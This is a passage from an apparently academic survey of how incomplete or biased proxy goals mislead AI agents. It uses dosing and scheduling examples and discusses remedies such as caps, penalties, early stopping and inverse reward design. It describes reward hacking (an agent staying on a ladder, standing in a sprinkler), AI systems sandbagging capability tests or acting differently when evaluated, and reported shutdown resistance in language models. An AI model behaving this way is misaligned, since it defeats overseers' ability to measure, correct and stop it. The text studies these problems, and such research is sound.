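*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a sharper counterexample. The agent can be in three states. The common state is worth 0 per unit of time spent there. The terminal goal, which the person wants for its own sake, is worth a large amount M. The instrumental goal, an unpleasant step on the way to the terminal goal, is worth −1.

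The agent can try to move on or stay where it is. An attempt to move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε and leads to the instrumental goal. From there the agent can move to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy is always to try to move on, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step.

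Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. The best policy earns about 9.8 per step. Suppose the proxy assigns the correct rewards to the common state and the terminal goal but gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, or 50. The agent collects 50 per step under the proxy by staying at the instrumental goal. Moving on would earn it only about 10.3, because it would spend most of its time waiting. So it stays, and the person gets −1 per step.

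Staying becomes the better choice under the proxy once the reward for the instrumental goal exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 9.9 here. The agent does exactly what the person wants if the proxy sets this reward at 9.8, but adopts the worst policy available if the proxy sets it at 10. The loss therefore jumps from zero to its maximum, whereas with a constant bias a slightly larger error causes a slightly larger loss.

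The jump comes from the shape of the feasible set. The shares of time that the agent can spend in each state form a flat triangle when plotted, because no policy reaches the terminal goal often. A small tilt in the objective is enough to move the best point from the top of the triangle to a far corner.

Designers may introduce such an error without noticing. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can treat the second case as the first. The method assumes people judge a step only by what it contains, but in their model people also consider what they expect to follow from it. With unlimited data on single steps, the method learns the wrong reward. In the three-state example, the agent then never leaves the instrumental goal if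 M is large enough.

They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for a minute and then for longer. If the proxy rewards the short exercises and cured patients stop coming, the therapist earns the most reward by repeating the short exercises forever. They also cite a real case from 2018, in which Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key it needed and stayed there.

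The proxy in the three-state example omits no attribute, so omissions are not the only errors that can do severe damage. But two features limit how far the example generalizes. First, the proxy's error is small only relative to M. It assigns a reward of 50 where the person's reward is −1, so the sign is wrong and not just the weight. Second, a larger M increases the gain the person misses, but their reward never falls below −1 per step, whereas an omission can drive utility arbitrarily low if the lower bounds allow it.

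Marklund and colleagues say their theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the most valuable states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding step toward them is easy to repeat. A long course of treatment with a single cure at the end fits that description, but painkiller doses do not.

### What it means to know the error

In the delegation model, the bias is a single number, and a principal who knows it doesn't need to know where it comes from. For example, a doctor who finds that the assistant consistently overshoots by five milligrams can set the right cap without learning that the assistant ignores the price.

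With an incomplete proxy, she is more likely to know that something is missing without knowing what it is. The principal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is in this position, and all she knows about the agent's behavior is that it will raise the proxy. Even if she knew which attribute would suffer, she would need its marginal value in each case to work out the agent's error, and its lower bound to work out how bad the outcome could get.

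Describing a constant overshoot of 0 to 100 milligrams to the nearest milligram takes seven bits, or seven yes-or-no answers. If the overshoot varies irregularly among a thousand kinds of patient, describing it takes about seven thousand bits. In their 2026 paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy built from a message of k bits can't contain more than k bits of information about the designer's preferences. Whether the proxy has a gap is a single yes-or-no question, so a designer who learns only that her proxy is wrong has learned almost nothing that would help her correct it.

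She may not even learn that much. Neth points out that a principal often can't measure her true utility, that the harm may come late, and that other causes may hide it. If complaints rise at the clinic while waiting times fall, either the scheduling assistant or the flu may be the cause.

Even a measured bias is reliable only while the marginal value of the omitted attribute stays the same. Suppose the doctor has confirmed the overshoot of five milligrams on hundreds of patients, and then the price of the drug doubles. The overshoot doubles too, because the doctor's ideal dose falls while the assistant gives every patient the same dose as before. Comparing the assistant's doses with its old ones would not reveal the change.

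## Delegate, ask or decide alone when the agent's goal is incomplete

Dessein showed that a principal does better to delegate to a slightly biased expert than to ask him for advice, but this result assumes that the expert has an ideal point past which he doesn't want to go. In the dosing example, a proxy that leaves out side effects has no dose at which to stop, so the doctor has to reconsider whether to delegate, ask for advice or decide alone.

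### Two assistants, three arrangements

If the drug is free, the doctor's payoff from a dose a is θa − a²/2, the pain relief minus the harm from side effects. The patient's need, θ, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and one unit of dose or need is 100 milligrams. The doctor's ideal dose equals θ. If she could see θ for every patient, her average payoff would be 1/6, or 0.167. On her own she gives everyone 50 milligrams and averages 0.125, so an assistant's knowledge is worth at most 0.042 per patient to her.

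One assistant gives ten milligrams too much, a constant bias of 0.1. Another ignores side effects, so it gives every patient the largest dose available, M. The doctor's average utility from its doses is M/2 − M²/2. The figures in the table are new calculations from this example, not published results.

| Assistant | Delegate freely | Delegate with the best list of doses | Ask | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
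| Overshoots by 10 mg | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Leaves out side effects, largest dose 100 mg | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Leaves out side effects, largest dose 200 mg | −1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Leaves out side effects, largest dose 1,000 mg | −45 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each payoff in the top row is 0.167 minus half the loss in the delegation model, so the row restates that model's results. The best list, the cap of 90 milligrams, adds less than 0.001 to the payoff.

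In the other rows, asking doesn't help the doctor. Suppose she gave 30 milligrams after one message and 70 after another. The assistant would send the message that leads to 70 whatever the patient needed, so she would learn nothing from it and would go back to 50. Giving the assistant a list of permitted doses works no better, because it always chooses the largest one.

The case for delegating to a slightly biased expert therefore depends on his choices still reflecting what he knows. When the overshooting assistant gives one patient 45 milligrams and another 75, the doctor benefits because the difference between the doses matches the difference between the patients. The assistant that leaves out side effects knows just as precisely what each patient needs, but it gives both the same dose, so better diagnostic equipment would not make it more useful to the doctor.

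### Side effects at too low a weight

Between these two cases is an assistant that counts side effects at a weight w below 1. It gives a dose of θ/w, and without a cap the doctor's average payoff is

(2w − 1)/(6w²).

This is at least 0.125 only if w is at least 2/3. It reaches zero at w = 1/2 and falls without limit as w nears 0. Giving side effects too much weight is much less dangerous. An assistant that gives them up to twice their proper weight still does at least as well as the doctor alone, and one that gives them an enormous weight prescribes almost nothing, so its payoff is near zero.

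Asking works better here than it does with a complete omission, because the assistant and the doctor nearly agree about patients who need very little. As in the constant-bias model, the assistant can credibly report only an interval. Each interval is now r times as long as the one below it, where r + 1/r = 4/w − 2, so the intervals become ever finer toward zero. At w = 0.8, r is about 2.6, so the top interval runs from 38 to 100 milligrams and the next from 15 to 38. The doctor's payoff in the most informative equilibrium is 1/(2(4 − w)).

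If she delegates with a cap instead, the best cap is 1/(2 − w), and her payoff is (3 − 2w)/(6(2 − w)²).

| Weight on side effects | Delegate freely | Delegate with the best cap | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.156 |
| 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| 0.25 | −1.33 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | −13.3 | 0.129 | 0.128 |

Free delegation beats asking only if w is above 4/5. Delegation with the right cap beats asking at every weight between 0 and 1, so Dessein's ranking still holds when the weight is wrong if the doctor can set the cap. She doesn't have to set it precisely to avoid a bad result, since a cap of 100 milligrams, the most any patient needs, gives her w(2 − w)/6, which is never negative.

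The best cap rises from 50 milligrams to 100 as w rises from 0 to 1. This fits Holmström's finding, as *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) summarises it, that an agent should get more discretion as his preferences come closer to the principal's. But to calculate the cap, the doctor must know how common each level of need is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this. In that setting, if the agent's bias is constant or shrinks as the state rises, the best arrangement combines a fixed default action with a separate range, with random boundaries, within which the agent can choose.

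An agent whose proxy omits side effects may still stop raising the dose. The term a²/2 might combine two effects, because each milligram relieves less pain than the one before and does more harm. Suppose the diminishing relief accounts for a share w of the term. An assistant that counts only relief then maximises θa − wa²/2 and gives a dose of θ/w, the same dose it would give if it counted side effects but weighted them too low. The figures in the second table therefore apply to it too. If w is at least two thirds, the doctor can delegate without a cap and do no worse than she would by deciding alone.

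In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use the multitask theory of incentives to reach a similar middle case. In their model, an AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and its evaluators score only some of them. The agent still gives the unscored qualities a share 1 − λ of their proper weight, where the "alignment gap" λ measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's goal, drives its behaviour. If we apply this model to the clinic and assume that the evaluators score relief correctly but ignore side effects, then w equals 1 − λ, and free delegation would match or beat deciding alone only if λ is at most 1/3. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which would be difficult if the agent can tell when it is being evaluated.

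They also argue that the number of gaps grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds a quality to check, and ten tools make 45 pairs. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluators cover tends to zero. In their model, however, a neglected quality cannot fall below zero, so the model has no counterpart to the payoff of −45.

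### Honest advisers

Asking does poorly because the adviser is assumed to send whatever message gets the dose it wants. An assistant that reports every patient's need truthfully gives the doctor the full 0.167, even if the doses it would choose itself are ruinous, because she can weigh the side effects herself. A rough report in five equal bands, like the one in the constant-bias example, still gets her 0.165.

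However, she has to ask the assistant about the patient's need, not for a recommended dose. An assistant that ignores side effects could sincerely recommend the largest dose available.

There is some encouraging evidence that AI advisers would be honest in this sense. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight language models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's adviser. Each model saw the state, a stated bias b and the payoff rule, and sent one message. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser distinguishes seven intervals at b = 0.01 and only two at b = 0.12. The models mostly reported the state plus their bias instead. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, their messages averaged 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. The averages exclude one model that too often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their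 own payoff made almost no difference.

Such reports are exaggerated, but a receiver who has learned the exaggeration from past cases can subtract it. The adviser in the theory would anticipate the subtraction. The models did not, although they had the ability. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. The models were given their bias in a prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about an adviser whose training rewarded it for the decisions that followed its advice.

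*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies that kind of training in theory and simulation. The adviser is a simple learning algorithm, which repeats messages that earned it a high reward. Its reward is highest when the action is b above the state. None of the equilibria with coarse messages is stable under this learning. In the simulations, the adviser ends up using one message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it keeps inflating its reports and the receiver keeps adjusting. This constantly changing language carries more information than the best equilibrium, and both sides do better. But the receiver in this model knows the adviser's current policy at every step, and few people who take advice from software know that. The result also doesn't extend to an adviser that is rewarded for ever larger doses, because this adviser's reward peaks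 at a particular action.

Honest advice is useful only if somebody has time to act on it. In the dosing example, the doctor gains at most 0.042 per patient from reading a report, compared with giving everyone 50 milligrams. If the time spent reading is worth more to her than that, she should ignore the assistant and give everyone 50 milligrams. With the overshooting assistant, she can save time better by handing over the decision, which still gets her 0.162.

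*Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations. It attributes the delegate's advantage to the fact that no human filters the AI's proposals before they are carried out. A user who feels compelled to check every action loses some of that benefit. But when the agent's proxy is incomplete, the user's check may be the only time anyone considers the omitted attribute.

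### When the principal does not know what the agent leaves out

So far, the doctor has known which kind of assistant she has. A principal who deploys an AI system usually has to guess, and recent models of delegation to AI differ mainly in what the principal is unsure about.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) allows the AI to have any preferences in its general framework, but the examples that work out caps on the AI's actions assume a constant bias b of unknown size. The best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², provided that no possible bias exceeds the cap. If the overshoot is equally likely to be 5 or 15 milligrams, the best cap is 89 milligrams, compared with 90 for a known overshoot of 10.

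Being unsure whether the assistant leaves something out matters far more. Suppose it leaves out side effects with probability p and otherwise shares the doctor's goal exactly. If the largest available dose is 1,000 milligrams, free delegation is worse than deciding alone once p exceeds about one in 1,100. A cap makes the risk tolerable. The best cap is 1/(1 + √p), which is 91 milligrams for p = 0.01 and 76 for p = 0.1. The payoffs are 0.165 and 0.157, respectively. These calculations are also new, and they agree with the formula that Bergemann and colleagues give for a bias so large that the AI always chooses the cap. So under a cap, the doctor can treat a complete omission as a very large bias.

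Asking the assistant about itself may not help the principal choose a cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that, when the size of the bias is unknown and no possible bias exceeds the best cap, no set of options improves on a single cap. The principal would like to restrict more biased systems more tightly, but those systems can pass themselves off as less biased. Capability tests have a similar limit, because a capable system can deliberately do badly, although a weak one can't fake a good score. If the more capable systems are less biased, tests let the principal set each cap as well as if she knew everything, but if the more capable systems are more biased, testing does no better than a common cap.

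The doctor can use the same cap to decide how far to trust advice. Suppose the adviser is honest with probability 0.9 and otherwise wants the largest dose. The doctor can believe every report of a need up to 76 milligrams and give 76 for any higher report, which again brings her 0.157. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, find a rule of this kind when the adviser is truthful with a known probability but may otherwise send any message, and the decision-maker wants the best worst-case result. Every optimal rule has a "trust region" within which she takes recommendations at face value.

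People may also be wrong about how well an AI shares their goals. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models the loss from delegating as the squared distance between what the user wants and what the AI does. A user who perceives only half of that distance will delegate to systems up to twice as far from her as she should. Her loss can then reach four times the loss from a default action, but no more, because beyond that point she perceives enough of the mismatch to stop delegating. The loss has no such limit when the AI's goal omits something and nobody has noticed.

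In some models, the agent may be hostile. In *Friend or Foe* by Fudenberg and Liang (2025), an AI that advises on a medical treatment is either fully aligned with the designer or wants exactly the opposite. The designer chooses which facts about patients the AI may use, and the AI's claims must agree with success rates she already knows. If only a quarter of patients need the treatment, and she shows the AI a fact that separates 1 percent of patients from the rest, the AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1 percent of patients.

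An assistant with an incomplete proxy is not hostile, but it can choose the same action as a hostile one, so the assumption is not always too pessimistic for it. In the dosing example, if the largest available dose is 200 milligrams or more, that dose is the worst possible one for every patient. An assistant that ignores side effects would prescribe it, as would one that wanted to harm the patient.

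The two differ again if the doctor sets limits across many patients at once. In a later version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) add limits on how often the AI may treat. A stricter limit works well in the dosing example. Suppose the doctor gives the assistant that ignores side effects a hundred patients and a hundred doses, from 1 to 100 milligrams, to use once each. To maximise total relief, it has to give the larger doses to the patients in greater need. The doctor's payoff is then about 0.166 per patient, compared with at most 0.125 from any list of doses for a single patient. A hostile assistant would give the larger doses to the patients in less need. If the proxy counted milligrams instead of relief, the assistant would have no reason to match doses to need.

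*Behavioural feasible set* cites both Dessein and the multitask theory as reasons for caution about AI decision support, and lists prudence, fairness and safety margins among the attributes that are hard to measure. Formal models tend to use only one of these two theories. Models that compare ways of sharing a decision mostly describe misalignment as distance or opposition between goals. Wang and Huang describe it as qualities missing from the agent's goal, but they study how effort shifts between qualities rather than ways of sharing a decision.

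Herrmann and colleagues come closest to covering both, since they allow the AI's utility function to differ from the principal's in any way. They prove that if a principal is willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent, she must agree with its ranking of all the options once she knows what it believes and wants. An agent whose proxy omits something she cares about fails this condition if two options differ enough in the omitted attribute. The condition is much weaker when she delegates a narrower range of decisions. If the doctor lets the assistant choose only between two painkillers with identical side effects, it doesn't matter that the assistant's proxy ignores side effects.

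## Which remedies fit a shifted goal and which fit an incomplete one

A designer who knows that an assistant overshoots by a constant amount can correct it with a single number. For example, the dosing assistant's objective leaves out the price of the drug, so it gives every patient five milligrams more than the doctor would. If the designer subtracts 5a from that objective, where a is the dose in milligrams, the assistant gives each patient the doctor's dose.

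The correction works because it changes what the assistant aims for, so the assistant has no reason to exaggerate. It would have a reason if the doctor only adjusted its advice. A principal who can't edit the agent's objective, as is the case with most human agents, can still cap the dose, but the cap removes little of the loss when the bias is small.

### Adding what is missing

Neither correction adds a missing attribute. If the assistant also leaves out side effects, subtracting 5a doesn't stop it from giving the largest dose to every patient it treats, and a cap only lowers that dose.

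A penalty can correct for an omitted attribute if the attribute is a known function of something the assistant can measure. In the dosing model, the harm from side effects is a²/2 and the assistant knows the dose a, so the designer can subtract a²/2 from the proxy without measuring side effects. But if the harm from drowsiness is 5 per milligram for most patients and 20 for drivers, the penalty works only if the charts record who drives.

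The designer doesn't have to get the penalty exactly right. If the drug is free, subtracting ca²/2 replaces the omission with a wrong weight of c on side effects. If needs are spread evenly, the doctor is at least as well off as when deciding alone for any c between 2/3 and 2.

She could also set a minimum for the omitted attribute, for example by forbidding consultations shorter than twelve minutes. In the example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), with utility x + y and the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, an agent that maximises x gives the principal a utility of 4.25 if y can fall to 0. Requiring y to be at least 3 raises this to 6.58. But the principal has to know which attribute needs a minimum, and the agent will still push down every other omitted attribute. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing the objective to specifying the constraints.

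### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider remedies for a principal who can't complete the objective. They keep the compactness condition, under which any omission can be ruinous, and also assume that the principal's utility is concave and resource use is convex. Roughly, each further increase in an attribute is worth no more to her than the last and takes no fewer resources to produce.

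Their Proposition 2 concerns an agent that leaves every omitted attribute at its starting level. The proxy is the principal's utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels. As long as the agent doesn't change them, the proxy equals her true utility, so whatever raises one raises the other.

Suppose the agent starts at x = 2 and y = 2 and its proxy is x. If it must hold y at 2, it uses the spare resources to raise x to 4 and then stops, which gives the principal 6 instead of 4.25. From x = 4 and y = 2, it can do nothing because no resources are left. The best state, with both attributes at 3.32, is worth 6.64, but the agent would have to lower x to reach it, and holding attributes fixed prevents such beneficial trades as well as harmful ones.

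It is harder to make an agent preserve many attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention research that tries to do this by limiting how much the agent changes the world overall, and they expect it to remain difficult. A scheduling assistant under such a limit might shorten fewer consultations, but it might also fail to fix room clashes. The limit is also a poor remedy for a constant bias, because a dosing assistant has to change the patient's condition to be useful.

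### Switching off or changing the proxy

Suppose the principal can check the state of the world at regular intervals and either send the agent a new proxy or switch it off. By Proposition 3, switching it off immediately gives her the best worst-case guarantee, a gain of zero. If she leaves it on, the agent might raise happiness by a thousandth of a unit while destroying a thousand units of beauty before she next looks, and this would count as an improvement under the proxy.

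Such an agent wastes resources, and it is very pessimistic to assume this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider an efficient agent, which changes no attribute more than it needs to. To raise y from 2 to 3 when x is 4, an efficient agent lowers x only to 3.58, which frees just enough resources.

With an efficient agent, the principal can choose the proxy by sensitivity, the utility she gains per unit of resources used on an attribute. In this example, the sensitivity of x is 1/(2^x ln 2), and the formula for y has the same form. At x = 4 and y = 2, the sensitivities are 0.09 and 0.36. Beauty (y) is four times as sensitive because another unit of it takes 4 units of resources, while another unit of happiness (x) takes 16. The table shows an agent that starts at this point with y as its proxy.

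| y (the proxy) | x | Utility, x + y | Sensitivity of y divided by that of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 1.50 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 1.00 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.25 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 0.05 |

The principal's utility rises while y is the more sensitive attribute and falls afterwards. Theorem 3 generalises this rise. If every attribute in the proxy is strictly more sensitive than every omitted one, then near the current state any efficient gain in the proxy also benefits the principal. An efficient agent lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy, so each small transfer moves resources to where they do her more good.

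Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. At each check, the principal names the attributes that are currently most sensitive, and her utility keeps rising as long as the agent doesn't move too far between checks. In the example, when the agent raises y by one unit between checks, her utility first rises to 6.58. If she lets the agent continue for another interval, y reaches 4 and her utility falls back to 6.

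The procedure can stall before it reaches the best state. With a third attribute z, for example, utility is x + y + z and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20. Suppose the proxy can contain only one attribute. At x = 2, y = 2 and z = 3.58, x and y are equally sensitive and z is a third as sensitive. An agent told to raise x should take resources from z, but it might take them from y, which would not help the principal.

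Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by combining both remedies. The proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed. The agent first trades z for x until both are 3, which raises utility from 7.58 to 8. It then trades one of them for y until those two are equal, which raises utility to 8.17. Repeating this leads to the best state, where utility is 8.21. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure always converges to an optimum, but concede that both remedies are hard to implement.

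### What the principal has to measure

Neth objects that this procedure requires the measurements the principal lacked when she turned to a proxy. Different attributes enter the proxy in different states, so she must be able to measure all of them. She must also know their sensitivities, which depend on her true utility. Neth sees little reason for a principal who can do both to use a proxy.

The objection is strongest against Proposition 5, where the agent has to weigh two attributes correctly and preserve the rest. Theorem 3 can require much less, because if the proxy contains a single attribute, the principal only has to know which attribute is the most sensitive. A doctor may know that another minute of consultation now matters more than a shorter wait without being able to put a number on either. But the agent must be able to measure the attribute the principal names. If nobody can measure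 beauty, the only proxy she can write at x = 4 and y = 2 is happiness, and every efficient gain in happiness lowers her utility, so she should switch the agent off.

Neth also considers requiring an agent's preferences to be consistent, as the axioms of decision theory demand. This would not help, because an agent's preferences can be consistent and still be wrong. The assistant that overshoots by five milligrams and the one that ignores side effects both have consistent preferences.

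His own proposal, which he calls chill optimization, requires less of the principal, who needs to know only whether her true utility is rising or falling. She gives the agent the best proxy she can think of and stops the agent when her utility starts to fall. Then she looks for a better proxy and starts again.

This rule doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement on the starting state, since things may get worse from the start. It also depends on noticing the decline promptly. If the principal in the table notices only after y has risen 0.68 past its best level, she has lost the whole gain. She might also stop an agent that is doing good if the decline has another cause. Neth adds that outside events can change the world so that a proxy that used to work no longer does.

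The agent must also let the principal switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though he finds it unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is probably easier to build an agent that accepts being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every state.

### Stopping before the proxy is exhausted

A principal who can't observe her true utility may still be able to estimate roughly how good her proxy is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use that estimate to derive a stopping rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

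They describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. As in Baker's model of performance measures, the angle between the proxy's direction and the true goal's direction shows how well the two match.

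At first the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the agent hits a face of the solid, it has to turn and slide along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal even though the proxy is still rising. The proxy rises more slowly the more sharply the agent has to turn.

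Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the agent when the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its unobstructed rate, where θ is now the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true goal. If she is confident that the angle is at most 30 degrees, the agent stops once the proxy rises at less than half its unobstructed rate. Beyond that point, the agent would start to do worse on some true goal within 30 degrees of the proxy.

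The same geometry applies to happiness and beauty. If the proxy is happiness, x, and the true goal is happiness plus beauty, x + y, the angle between them is 45 degrees and its sine is 0.71. From x = 2 and y = 2, the agent moves straight to x = 4, where it runs out of resources. Continuing along the edge would raise x by only 0.24 per unit of distance, which is less than 0.71, so the agent stops there and the principal's utility is 6 instead of 4.25. If she wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the agent would continue until her utility was 5.67. If she believed it was below 3 degrees, the agent would cut beauty to 0.

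Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding overoptimisation is essential.

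The rule requires a sound upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too high, the agent only stops too soon, but if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. These estimates can miss an attribute that is absent from the data and overlooked by the experts, which makes the angle larger than the designer thinks.

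When a goal is off by a known, constant amount, subtracting that amount is simpler than stopping the agent early. For example, if an assistant gradually raises each dose toward a target that is five milligrams too high, it would have to stop exactly five milligrams short. A designer who can arrange that can also lower the target by five milligrams.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues limit the agent by comparing it with a base policy that the principal already trusts, such as ordinary human driving. The agent maximises

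proxy reward − λ√χ²,

where χ² measures how far the states it visits and the actions it takes depart from those under the base policy. The penalty is small for slight changes and large when the agent makes a habit of something rare. Suppose human drivers spend 1 percent of their time stopped on ramps. For an agent that spends 2 percent of its time there, √χ² is about 0.1, and for one that spends half its time there it is about 4.9.

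The penalty's coefficient is λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is its correlation with the true reward there. If the correlation is perfect, λ is zero and no penalty is needed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the base policy in true reward. If the gain in proxy reward is large enough relative to the penalty, the bound is positive, so the agent is certain to improve. They cannot guarantee that any policy will meet this condition.

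They tested the method in five simulations. In one, the agent waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In another, a chatbot learns from a small model of human ratings, and a larger model stands in for the true goal. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

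| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every simulation and improved on the base policy. In traffic and blood glucose, the agent gained about 85 percent of what training on the true goal would have gained. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, it gained only 11 percent, and the best variant gained 21 percent. This fits the idea that staying close to a base policy can limit the damage from an omission but can't supply the missing attribute. But a single simulation is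 weak evidence for this, since the base policy there may have been a poor starting point.

The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Chatbot developers commonly penalise differences in the action chosen at each step. In the pandemic and blood glucose simulations, these penalties failed to improve on the base policy because small differences add up, as they did with the insulin doses.

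The method also limits the agent's reach, which Herrmann and colleagues count among the reasons to delegate. The guarantee covers only policies restricted to things the base policy sometimes does. The method therefore penalizes an agent for finding a new and better treatment as much as for finding a new way to cheat.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't do. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst true goal that has the assumed correlation, r, with the proxy. The resulting penalty is similar, but much heavier when the correlation is weak. On a standardised proxy, its coefficient relative to the proxy reward is √(1 − r²)/r. At r = 0.4 the coefficient is 2.3, compared with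 0.9 under the older rule, but at r = 0.9 the two are nearly equal.

Their agents did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. They also tried a version for designers who know which attributes matter but not their weights. This version did best under the worst possible weights on the attributes it was given, but its performance fell when the true goal included others. The general version, which assumes no list of attributes, lost little performance in that case. A list of attributes therefore helps when the weights are wrong, but relying on an incomplete list again leaves out part of the true goal.

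Sometimes no penalty strength works. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in four small grid worlds: a safe one, one that exploits a flaw in the reward, and the best one by the true goal. They asked whether any penalty strength would rank the best policy above the other two. In one world, no strength did so in any of ten training runs. In the others, the answer depended heavily on how they added randomness to the policies and measured the distance between them. They ranked finished policies rather than training new ones under the penalty, so the test can't rule out that training would find a good compromise. One of the worlds was a version of the tomato task, in which Laidlaw and colleagues had succeeded with a different base policy.

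Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the agent's experiences instead. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the system forecasts how it would behave after learning from it and after ignoring it. It then scores both forecasts by its current estimate of what is valuable and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In one test, the agent must move a box up, but a faulty tile gives five points for an action that moves the box down. An agent that has already learned to value moving the box up rejects the experience of pressing the tile.

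In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But it needs initial data free of such exploits, and it can't detect a flaw it has already learned to value. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent collects boosts instead of following the track. If its estimate already assigns the boosts a high value, the screening won't catch this behavior. Similarly, a scheduling assistant that has only learned to value short waits would approve of shorter consultations. The method suits a proxy that was adequate during early training but fails in new situations.

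### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An agent can also treat its proxy as evidence of what the designer wants, as *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposes. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to behaviour that serves her true goal in the training environment. The agent starts with a range of possible true goals and gives more weight to those that would make her choice of proxy sensible.

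Suppose the clinic's managers tested the scheduling assistant in a simulation in which every consultation lasted fifteen minutes. Rewarding short waits would have worked well there whether or not the managers cared about the length of consultations, so their choice of this proxy should not change the assistant's estimate of how likely they are to care. In the real clinic, the assistant can cut consultations to five minutes. Suppose this is worth 2 to the managers if they don't care about length and −10 if they do. If both are equally likely, the expected value of the cut is −4, and the assistant should leave consultations alone. It should cut them only if the probability that the managers care about length is below one in six.

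The assistant can be this cautious only if some of the goals it considers possible depend on the length of consultations. The designer doesn't have to know that she forgot this attribute, or what weight it deserves, but someone has to include it among the attributes that might matter. This requires much less than specifying a complete objective, though it could still fail for an attribute that nobody has thought of.

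Inverse reward design is of little use against a constant bias, because the bias is as large in training as anywhere else. If the dosing assistant's target was also five milligrams too high for the test patients, the method would treat the higher doses as evidence of what the doctor wants.

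## What trained AI systems show

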